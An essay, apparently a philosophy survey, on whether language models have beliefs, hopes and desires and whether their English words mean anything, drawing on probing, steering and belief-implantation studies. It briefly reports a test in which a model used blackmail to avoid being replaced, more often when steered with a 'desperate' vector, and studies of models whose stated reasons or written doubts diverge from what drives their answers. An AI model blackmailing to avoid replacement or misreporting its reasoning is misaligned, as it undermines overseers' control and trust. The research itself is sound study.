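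When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted B with over 90% confidence from the first step onward. Its prediction did change on a question about the programming language Python. It first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38 the written reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

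Signs of doubt in the text were fairly informative about the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 easy responses, that confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. Reconsideration, backtracking or sudden realisation appeared in 2% of the steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. But the order of events varied between models. In DeepSeek-R1's easy responses, written reconsiderations tended to follow a change in the probe's output, whereas in GPT-OSS they tended to come first. The pattern also depended on how many steps apart the researchers counted as close.

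Boppana and colleagues call the early cases *performative*, since the model goes on writing as though it had not decided. That label may be too harsh, because someone who is 90% sure of an answer can sensibly go through the options again, and the Python question shows that 90% confidence can be misplaced. But checking rarely changed much. On the easy questions, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and cut the text by 68%. So the sentence "I need to recall this term" is a bad guide to how close the model is to settling on an answer, even if the sentence is sincere.

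The probe also detects something less than a belief. It predicts a letter, which, like the bare answer "Paris", has no truth condition without its question. It also predicts what the model will say, which may not be what the model treats as true. The letter would also be settled if the model was going to give a wrong answer that would please the user. Combining this probe with a truth probe on the full statement of each option would help to distinguish answers the model treats as true from those it doesn't.

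### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

When Anna plans her route to hospital as if the bridge were shut, she accepts that it is shut without believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) takes this distinction between acceptance and belief from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, and notes that people can choose to accept something for practical reasons but can't simply choose to believe it. The paper also distinguishes acceptance from imagining that a claim is true, which doesn't make the claim a premise for action.

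Some researchers use "acceptance" in nearly the opposite way, to avoid the question. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition, under which a system accepts a claim if it acts as though it were certain the claim is true. This is easy to test by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. But people can also act as though they were certain of a claim they only accept in Cohen's sense, so the definition can't distinguish what he calls belief from what he calls acceptance.

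Under Cohen's distinction, a fact supplied in a prompt looks accepted rather than believed, because the model uses it to write oven software but often drops it when told to say what it actually believes. Darwin's false beliefs are closer to imagination in the lightly trained model, which uses them in later reasoning only about a third of the time. A plausible fact learned from synthetic documents looks most like a belief, because the model relies on it across tasks and keeps it when nothing in the conversation requires it to.

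An experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this way of sorting the cases. They added a notice to every synthetic document saying that it was false and had been inserted to mislead language models. Training on these documents still implanted most of the claims, and the notice weakened only the flagrant ones. They then trained a model instead on conversations full of the same claims, with a system prompt telling it to *pretend* that they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. The instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation.

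The notice also points to a difference from human belief, since a person who read thousands of articles, each labelled as a fabrication, would not normally come to believe them. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect either. Yet Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that a source's reliability did affect a model's activations when the claim was in the prompt. So models can take the quality of evidence into account when reading a prompt, but seem to do so much less during training. A model therefore uses an implanted claim much as a person uses a belief, but acquires it differently.

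Resistance to argument is hard to interpret for the same reason. Slocum and colleagues reasonably count it as evidence of belief, since people don't give up their beliefs at the first objection. But belief is also supposed to respond to evidence, and a model that maintains a false claim after four turns of good counterarguments does badly by that standard. A better test would include both weak and strong arguments and measure whether the model responds more to the strong ones.

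### Which sentences state the content

A researcher can't put a model's internal state into words just by copying the sentence the model wrote. The sentence is a good candidate if the model still relies on it when the task, language and role change, and also draws the conclusions that follow from it. "Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022" may meet these conditions for a model that has learned it from synthetic documents. If so, the common view applies as it does to Anna, and the model's belief is false because the sentence is false, subject to the doubts about whether the internal signal means "true" or something close to it.

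Sometimes no single sentence accurately describes what a model believes. "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" overstates the inconsistent model's belief, because the model uses the law in calculations but rejects it when checking a text for errors. Describing both behaviors is more accurate and doesn't attribute a belief either way.

The right sentence may also be one that the model hasn't written yet. While DeepSeek-R1 was still writing that it was searching its memory, the best statement of its view was probably option B, written as a full answer. The researcher has to construct that sentence from the question and the letter, which is possible only because the test supplied four options in advance.

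When a model plays a character, a sentence that expresses its internal state usually has to say whose view it is. If a model playing Darwin writes that the aether transmits light waves, "Darwin thought that the aether transmits light waves" may better express its internal state. The two sentences have different truth conditions, since one depends on how light travels and the other on what Darwin thought. The model could therefore write something false by relying on a state that is true. The second probe shows that the activations contain information about Darwin's views. To show that this information produces the answer, someone would have to steer along that direction and check whether the model's answer about the aether changes when it plays Darwin but not when it answers as the assistant.

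## Hopes and goals in language models

Evidence that a model treats a sentence as true is not evidence that it hopes for anything. A person can hope that a bridge is open without believing that it is. The standard account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls it, is that to hope for an outcome is to want it and to believe that it is possible. Many philosophers add that the person must not be certain of the outcome.

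Let *c* be Ben's credence that the bridge is open, meaning his degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *D* be how much better he thinks things would be with the bridge open than with it shut. On the standard account, Ben hopes that the bridge is open if and only if

*D* > 0 and 0 < *c* < 1

If Ben saw cars crossing, *c* would rise to 1 and he would be glad, not hopeful. If he saw that the deck had fallen into the river, *c* would drop to 0 and he could only wish. He can hope at any credence in between, so hope doesn't require optimism. People hope for miraculous cures they don't expect.

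### Hope and despair at the same odds

Suppose Ben and Clara run a café beside a bridge that has closed for repairs. They have an equally strong desire for it to reopen by summer, and both put the chance at 5%. Ben reads every notice from the engineers and plans a summer menu, while Clara has given up. Ben hopes the bridge will reopen in time while Clara despairs of it, although *c* and *D* are the same for both. David Hume's version of the account has particular trouble explaining Clara's despair, because it implies that we can't help hoping for anything good that we are unsure of.

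A defender of the standard account could say that Clara secretly thinks the reopening is impossible, or no longer wants it. That is probably true of some people who despair, but it needn't be true of all. The encyclopedia suggests that hope also involves a distinctive emotional engagement with the outcome. Other proposals are that the hopeful person sees a way for it to come about, or dwells on the chance of success more than on the odds against it. Philosophers haven't agreed on what the standard account leaves out, so there is no complete list of conditions to check a machine against. But all these proposals add to the standard account, so a state that doesn't meet the standard conditions isn't a hope on any of them.

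### The same content in four states of mind

Suppose the bridge is working again, and consider the sentence "The bridge will be open at noon". A ferry also crosses the river and takes just as long, so most travellers don't mind which they use. The council is more likely to keep the bridge open if people phone to ask.

| | Thinks the bridge will probably be open (*c* = 0.9) | Thinks it will probably be shut (*c* = 0.2) |
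|---|---|---|
| Wants it open | Drives to the bridge and phones the council | Takes the ferry and phones the council |
| Doesn't mind | Drives to the bridge and doesn't phone | Takes the ferry and doesn't phone |

People in the top row hope and people in the left column believe, so people in the top left box do both. The sentence has the same truth condition in all four boxes, so we can't use it to tell which of these states a person is in. To find out, we have to look at the person's route, which depends on what they expect, and their phone call, which depends on what they want.

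This fits Stalnaker's definitions, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes. Someone who desires *P* tends to act in ways that would bring *P* about if their beliefs were true. Someone who believes *P* tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if *P* and their other beliefs were true.

If the phone call raises the chance of an open bridge by Δ, its expected value is Δ × *D*. For example, if the café takes £300 more when the bridge is open and a call adds two percentage points, the call is worth £6. This value doesn't depend on the credence *c*, so Ben has as much reason to phone when *c* is 0.2 as when it is 0.9. The credence matters only at the extremes, because no call can raise a chance that is already 1 or make an impossible outcome possible.

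A hope-like state in a machine should therefore meet four conditions:

- It represents a whole outcome, such as the bridge being open at noon, and not just the concept of a bridge or of hope.
- It leads the system to make the outcome more likely when it can.
- It goes away when the system learns that the outcome is certain or impossible.
- Researchers can change how much the system wants the outcome without changing how likely it takes the outcome to be, and vice versa.

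The second condition doesn't help with outcomes the system can't affect. For example, people hope for good weather, and the only signs may be that they keep checking the forecast and are pleased or disappointed by it.

### Agents that store their goals in English

Hopes are easiest to look for in language agents, because they keep their goals in files anyone can read. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss the agents that Park and colleagues built for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory and records what it observes in English in a file called a memory stream. Every night, its language model uses the agent's goals and important memories to write a plan for the next day.

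Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes *P* if its memory stream contains a sentence meaning *P*, and desires *P* if the file contains "You desire that *P*". This is close to Fodor's picture of belief and desire boxes, except that the inner language is English and desires are marked by an opening phrase instead of being stored in a separate box. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of Smallville, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

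This agent does well on content and motivation. Its goal is fulfilled if the party takes place, and its actions made that more likely. A researcher could alter its beliefs and desires separately by editing different lines of the file. The researcher could also test for uncertainty by adding a line saying that the mayor has banned all parties and checking whether the invitations stop. If they did, and if they also stopped once the party was certain to go ahead without them, the agent would have something very like a hope on the standard account.

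One objection is that the stored words may not keep their English meanings. A programmer could change the agent so that it reverses every goal before saving it and reverses it again when reading it back. The file would then contain "Do not hold a party", but the agent would still send out invitations. The file would mislead anyone who took it at face value, much as the English sentences on Otto's screen would.

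The reply is that the words don't need their usual meanings as long as we can recover a translation from how the system works. Here, we read the program, find the two reversals, and translate "Do not hold a party" as a plan to hold one. This reply works when ordinary program code changes the meaning. But the meaning of "You desire that *P*" also depends on how the language model responds to it, which nobody can learn by reading the program. A researcher may have to look inside the network to tell whether the model treats the line as a goal to pursue or as a fact about a character in a story.

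### Preferences in the activations

The best evidence of something like wanting inside a network comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeatedly offered two open models a choice of two tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and gave each task a utility score that best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics excluded from training. For a larger Qwen model, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

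The probe's direction, called a preference vector in the paper, also affected Gemma's choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. The same method did not produce a comparable effect in Qwen.

To check that the probe wasn't just detecting a task's subject, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. Harmful tasks normally scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on the same topics, but they scored 1.15 higher when Gemma played the evil character. A similar probe trained on a text-encoding model, which represents what a text is about, still scored the harmful tasks lower. So the preference vector appears to reflect how favourably the current character regards a task.

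This passes a version of the motivation test, but there is nothing here to hope for. The preferred outcome is that the model does one task rather than the other, and the model can bring that about just by choosing the task. Like a truth probe's score, a preference score doesn't specify what it is about, which has to be read from the task paired with it.

The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. One simple explanation is that the models prefer to say true things. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) propose that a single direction represents both what is good and what is true. They gave another Qwen model 175 statements of value, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most. A statement's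 position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision to support or oppose it. For simple claims about alphabetical order, positions along the same direction almost perfectly matched those on a separately derived truth axis.

Steering along the direction changed the model's factual answers and the reasoning it gave for them. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards the wrong answer about whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". We might call this wishful thinking in a person, and it would be evidence that belief and desire are not independent.

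But the direction may represent agreement. Someone who agrees that the bridge *should* be open accepts a claim about value, but may not want it open enough to phone the council. A better test would take a neutral sentence, such as "It will rain tomorrow", and vary the evidence for rain separately from the model's reasons to want it. If one direction responded to both, belief and desire would share a representation.

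### Whether preferences lead to effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. Seven models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and their choices were consistent. The researchers then told each model that it was entering a contest and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. For example, a winning essay about bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's preferences.

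This experiment comes close to testing for a hope on the standard account. The prize is uncertain, the model has said it prefers it, and better work would make winning it more likely. No model did reliably better work for the prizes it preferred on any of the four kinds of task (essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese). Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. The models could have done better, because telling them to make the greatest possible effort improved their work on all four.

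In an online discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes the same experiment, a reader suggested that the models could tell the contest was fake. The researchers replied that the models rarely showed suspicion in their written reasoning. They added that the models submitted worse entries in the same contest when the prize was harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. This second point complicates their conclusion that we should assume by default that models lack desires, because we would expect someone who didn't want a bioweapon to do worse work when winning would fund it. The worse entries could also be a mild form of the refusals that developers train into models.

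Another reader mentioned *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models' reports of their motivation matched the tasks they chose. The researchers answered that a model's report that it likes a task may only be a prediction that it will do the task well. In their contest, they kept the task fixed and changed only what winning would achieve. So the null result is strong evidence against desires for distant outcomes named in a prompt, but weaker evidence about preferences between tasks.

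### Separating what a model wants from what it expects

One action can fit many combinations of belief and desire, as in the earlier example of the dog digging for a bone or for a disguised Gutenberg Bible. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by measuring belief separately. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, then asked for a diagnosis in another conversation.

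Let *q* be the model's probability that the patient is ill, *M* the cost of missing an illness, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. A diagnosis of "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and a diagnosis of "well" has an expected cost of *qM*. If the model must choose one of the two and wants the lower cost, it should say "ill" when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed illness and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for diagnosing illness is a probability of 0.5. If a missed illness is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1. So a model that gives a probability of 0.3 and still says "ill" is acting as if a missed illness were more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The diagnosis alone wouldn't show this, because a model that thought the patient was probably ill could make the same diagnosis while treating both mistakes as equally bad.

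Yamin and colleagues also let the models defer the decision, and estimated the costs from many cases. The models' choices fitted these costs fairly consistently. But all the models had trouble describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting different ones when told to. The method also relies on the model stating its probability accurately, so an error in measuring the belief makes the measure of the desire less accurate too.

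Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models gave for their choices with what seemed to drive them. In one theme, models chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, then named the most important factor. The researchers used 400 training problems per theme to estimate how much weight each model gave each factor. In an invented example, each level of safety adds 0.9 to a drug's score and each level of efficacy adds 1.2. If drug A is two levels safer and one level less effective than drug B, its score is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 higher than B's, which gives a 65% chance of choosing A, with safety as the main reason.

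These weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the factor that models named matched the estimated main factor only 61.0% of the time. In some mismatches, the two factors were nearly tied. To see which account was better, Freedman and Toni removed one factor at a time in 314 mismatches. Removing the estimated main factor changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the factor the model had named.

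If models often misreport why they chose one drug over another, a model's saying "I hope this helps" is weak evidence that it wants to help. A preference may guide a model's choices without the model having a matching explicit desire.

### Emotion concepts

Since hope seems to involve feeling as well as wanting, representations of emotion might account for the difference between Ben and Clara. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a direction they call an emotion vector.

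These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, though the rest of the message was the same. The vectors also affect what the model does. It was more likely to choose an activity when steered with "blissful" and less likely when steered with "hostile". In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common.

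Even so, an emotion vector doesn't specify what the emotion is about. The vector for "terrified" has the same direction whether the danger is an overdose or a burglar, and a vector for hope made this way would be the same whether the hope is for an open bridge or a successful party. The content has to come from elsewhere in the activations, and the experiments don't show how the model connects it to the emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls the experiments the strongest current evidence of their kind, but says they concern emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

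Hopes also last, so Ben still hopes the bridge will reopen while he is talking about football. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage, whoever is speaking. They trained another probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It did well on most of the test dialogues but also responded to ordinary documents that had little emotional content, so they doubted that it had found a lasting emotional state. A model might still track an emotion by looking back at earlier text when needed.

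### Reading the content of a goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to finding the content of a goal. They asked a model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through a grid of open squares and walls to a goal square. Probes on its activations recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and also some of the moves it was about to make. The model's actions broadly fitted this map.

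The goal is fulfilled when the agent reaches the square. But the location of the goal square is also a fact about the grid, so a probe that finds it may be detecting the agent's belief about where the goal is rather than its desire to get there. Moving the goal on the agent's internal map wouldn't settle this, because an agent with a false belief about the location would also go to the wrong square. A better test would keep the map the same and tell the agent to avoid the square. Any change in the activations would be a candidate for the difference between wanting to reach the square and wanting to avoid it.

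Behaviour can't settle what the agent wants either. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. It may have wanted the key, thought it might need it, or followed a habit of collecting keys.

The evidence for hope is much weaker than the evidence for belief. Researchers have found internal signals that track whether specific sentences are true, and steering those signals has changed a model's conclusions. None of the studies of preferences, emotions and goals covered here identifies a state that is directed at a particular uncertain outcome and leads the model to work toward it. A researcher could look for one by describing an outcome to a model and varying how good and how likely it is, with probabilities that include 0% and 100%. A hope-like state should appear only when the outcome is both desirable and uncertain. It should also change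 with the outcome described, and steering it should change how hard the model works for that outcome.

### Whether a model's desires are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Because a model's behaviour changes so much with the prompt, it is hard to see its actions as different ways of pursuing one goal. Coding agents are better candidates for having goals, since they can make a plan, carry it out over many steps and change it when a test fails. But their users set their goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Training may also have left them with competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

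The source of a goal seems the least important of these worries. People take on goals from employers and still want to achieve them, and the party-planning agent in Smallville pursued its goal sensibly even though a programmer had written that goal. A short session isn't decisive either, because a person could hope for something for only an hour. The competing tendencies are harder to dismiss. If a slight rewording of the request changes which outcome the model works towards, there may be no fact about which outcome would fulfil its desire.

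Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain this varied behaviour. The contest results fit this fairly well, since the models worked harder when the user asked them to but not when their own preferred outcome was at stake. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models follow instructions without wanting anything. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to test whether a model finds another way to please the user when following the instructions would clearly displease them.

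## Whether a model's English is its developers' English

Almost every experiment on a model's beliefs and preferences uses English sentences, and researchers interpret the results by what those sentences mean in English. This would be a mistake if models and their developers had no public language in common. If a chatbot replied "The bridge is open", we could then infer no more about its internal states than we can infer about a person's beliefs from a sentence in a language we have not yet interpreted.

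A model and its developers appear to share a language. Developers train models largely on text that people wrote, much of it in English, and the models reply in English that people understand and act on. Anyone who denies this has to say what the model lacks. One candidate is contact with the things that words stand for. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people and learns to imitate their talk perfectly. As Koch retells their argument in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus has never been on land and can't connect the word "coconut" to anything there, so it doesn't know what the word means. Another candidate is the intention to talk about something.

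### How a community fixes what a word refers to

People often use words for things they have never encountered and couldn't identify. Suppose Luke, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads an article that consists of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. If Luke repeats it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. He refers to Peano even though his only belief about him is false.

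Kripke explained this in two steps. Someone first fixes what a name refers to, for example by naming a baby. Other people then pick up the name from those who already use it and pass it on. Luke's article refers to Peano because a chain of speakers and writers connects it to him, not because of anything Luke knows. Putnam made a similar point about "gold". People who can't tell gold from other metals can still use the word to refer to gold, because others in their community can recognise it. Philosophers call this position *externalism*, since it says that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to.

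Burge extended externalism from words to beliefs with his example of two communities that use "arthritis" differently. Cappelen and Deutsch point out in *Reference Without Deference* that an example using a name would have worked equally well. Max knows almost nothing about Alfred except that he is a doorman in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been given that name and taken that job, Max would have heard the same things but would be thinking about the twin.

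### Reference inherited from training text

In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used Luke's case to argue that a language model's words may refer too. The training text is more than a collection of shapes, because people wrote "Peano" in it to refer to Peano. The text links the model to Peano much as an article links Luke to him. Similarly, the octopus may not need to see a coconut if it hears the word from people who have.

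However, Kripke held that a speaker joins a chain only if they intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they got it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain.

Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that they can meet the purpose of Kripke's condition without them. That purpose is to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. An intention does this in people, while training does it in a model by adjusting the model until it uses words as the training text does. On his account, the name then keeps its reference unless whoever is using it forms an intention to change it, which something without intentions can't do. He thinks the same is true of words for kinds of thing, such as "water", "tiger" and "money". His conclusion is about the words in a model's output and leaves open whether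 the model itself refers to anything, since the words in a book refer to things even though the book doesn't.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training treats text only as data about which words follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" appears in books of philosophy doesn't need to know what Kant meant, and doesn't join any chain by counting. But a model also uses "Kant" in new sentences, mostly where people would use it, so it continues their practice in a way that a word count does not. The article also relies partly on ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings, which are weak evidence. It still concludes that a model's sentences can be true or false, because designers built the model to give true answers, much as they build a thermostat to display the right temperature. It therefore agrees with Koch that the names refer, but disagrees about why.

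Cappelen and Deutsch think Kripke's condition is wrong even for people. In their counterexample, an anarchist who has read Kripke has trained himself never to intend to use a name as other people do. He asks his neighbour about the noise at night and learns that it comes from a newborn baby, Alpha. When he then complains that Alpha makes a ruckus at night, he is plainly talking about the baby. One could reply that deference is a matter of how someone behaves, but Cappelen and Deutsch answer that he could refuse to behave deferentially too.

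The anarchist example shows that people can refer without one particular intention. But the anarchist has many other attitudes, such as wishing that Alpha would stop screaming, so the example doesn't show that something without any attitudes could refer. Koch's argument from training is more useful for a system that may have no attitudes.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag doubts that a word's history is enough to fix its reference. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since XYZ played no part in how people here came to use the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has pointed at also contained oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both. Ostertag considers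 an appeal to chemists, who might use "water" in scientific work only for pure H₂O, but finds that even they use the word differently for different purposes. He accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference turned out not to require deference, but he has doubts about both.

Theories of how "water" first got its reference must explain why the word does not refer to oxygen. English speakers have evidently solved this problem somehow, and a newcomer can use the word with the same reference without solving it again. The same is true of a model if training is a way of joining English speakers' practice, and Koch gives a good reason to think it is, at least for words that the model uses as its training text does.

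### A name that the model makes up

A model can't inherit the reference of a name that it has just invented. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use such names to test *bibliotechnism*, the view that models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied sentence has what they call *derivative* meaning, which comes from the person who wrote the original. It would have this meaning even if the wind had blown the page into the photocopier.

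Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald first show that bibliotechnism can account for these. They describe a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The sentence gets its structure from one human source and its name from another. A program that picks single words at random might also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald don't count the result as a meaningful sentence, because only luck put the words together. They think a language model is more like the program that replaces names. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, so whether its output makes sense depends on whether its training text did.

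Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the model can't have copied the reference. In a harder version of the task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses the names to describe it, so the things named are new as well as the names. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this, in order to see what would follow. Models that write software do something similar when they name a new function and then use that name correctly.

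A defender of bibliotechnism could say that people still supply the reference at some other point, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities. The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task too. The designers might have intended whatever the model writes to be meaningful, as the makers of a thermometer intend every reading to stand for a temperature. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes, but the name would seem to refer even if a random process had generated the prompt. They find the reader the most promising source of reference, though a reader would understand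 a sentence just as well if the wind had drawn it in sand.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This accounts for what it wrote and helps predict how it would answer further questions about her. Whether the model really has this intention depends on what intentions are. According to *interpretationism*, Davidson's and Dennett's approach to beliefs and other attitudes, the model has the intention if attributing it explains the model's behaviour well. An interpretationist should therefore treat the invented name as direct evidence that the model has intentions.

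Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, only that it is reasonable to give it some credence. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that it is true. If it is true, the invented names raise the probability that models have intentions from 0.4 to 0.8. If it is false, the probability stays at 0.1. Before hearing about the names, this person's overall probability is

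0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

and afterwards it is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The evidence makes a difference, but how much depends mostly on the person's opinion of interpretationism.

It is also less clear than it seems that the name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre, something besides those facts must make it so. More questions might settle the matter. A researcher could also check whether the model's activations carry information about Robespierre, and not Saint-Just, while it writes the invented name. If they do, that would be evidence of a reference inside the model that doesn't rest only on how well the intention explains its behaviour.

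### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences are not really English at all, even when they look exactly like it. Their argument has two premises:

- A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes.
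- Language models do not have those attitudes.

It follows that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, so they are neither true nor false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an ambiguous word to support the premise about meaning. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that the animal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention fixes the meaning even when her listeners reasonably interpret her differently. They extend the point to all words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian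 English.

This doesn't require speakers to think about linguistic conventions whenever they talk, because the intentions can be implicit. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and she intends to talk about the animal if the animal concept leads her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the way models process text shows that they lack even implicit intentions. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Training teaches a model only to predict tokens. They say that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place to consult, only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

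Some of this is wrong about current models. The list for "bat" is always the same when it enters the model, but in later layers it differs depending on whether the preceding passage was about caves or cricket. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) contrasts models like these with older systems, which gave each word one fixed list. If a model writes "bat" because of a state that it uses for the animal and not for the equipment, it has at least part of what Sita has. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims in English also gave the same false answers in Arabic and Korean, so models probably store more than facts about tokens.

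Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and write the same sentences. They conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning.

An externalist can accept the example and reject the conclusion. Max would have the same history whichever twin he had heard about, but he would be thinking about a different man in each case. Similarly, two identical models could write sentences with different meanings because they learned from different communities. The example is also harder to describe in detail than it sounds. People write about what happens around them, so most changes in what their words meant would also change which sentences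 they wrote. The exceptions are carefully matched changes, like the swapped reading of Karl's sentences about the two bridges.

Anyone who holds that models' sentences are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an *ersatz* meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, as they might treat a trail an ant accidentally left in the sand. On this view, when a chatbot writes "a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", there is no fact about what "bat" means, and readers choose the animal because that makes the sentence relevant and useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, because copying preserves what the original author meant, but deny that language models preserve meaning in this way.

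On this view, a chatbot that gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine has not said anything false. That is hard to accept, and Koch's account avoids it without attributing intentions to models. But the disagreement matters less for research on internal states than it might seem, because even an ersatz meaning has a truth condition, and a researcher can still ask whether any state inside the model has the same one.

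### Shared inferences in place of truth conditions

Another approach is to set reference aside and ask which inferences people and models share. Arai and Tsugawa apply the philosopher Robert Brandom's *inferentialism*, on which the meaning of a sentence comes from the inferences that a community treats as correct. On this view, "the drawbridge is open" means different things to drivers and sailors because they draw different conclusions from it. We would test whether a model shares its developers' English by checking which conclusions it draws and how it responds to correction, without first having to decide whether it has intentions.

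Arai and Tsugawa also argue against applying truth-conditional theories to models. In their view, truth for a model is relative to its training data, so the model produces sentences without regard to their truth conditions. On a truth-conditional theory, those sentences would then be meaningless, which Arai and Tsugawa find implausible. But a sentence can have a truth condition even if whatever produced it is insensitive to the truth. For example, a photocopied sentence about when Shakespeare was born is true or false, even though the photocopier isn't sensitive to his birth date.

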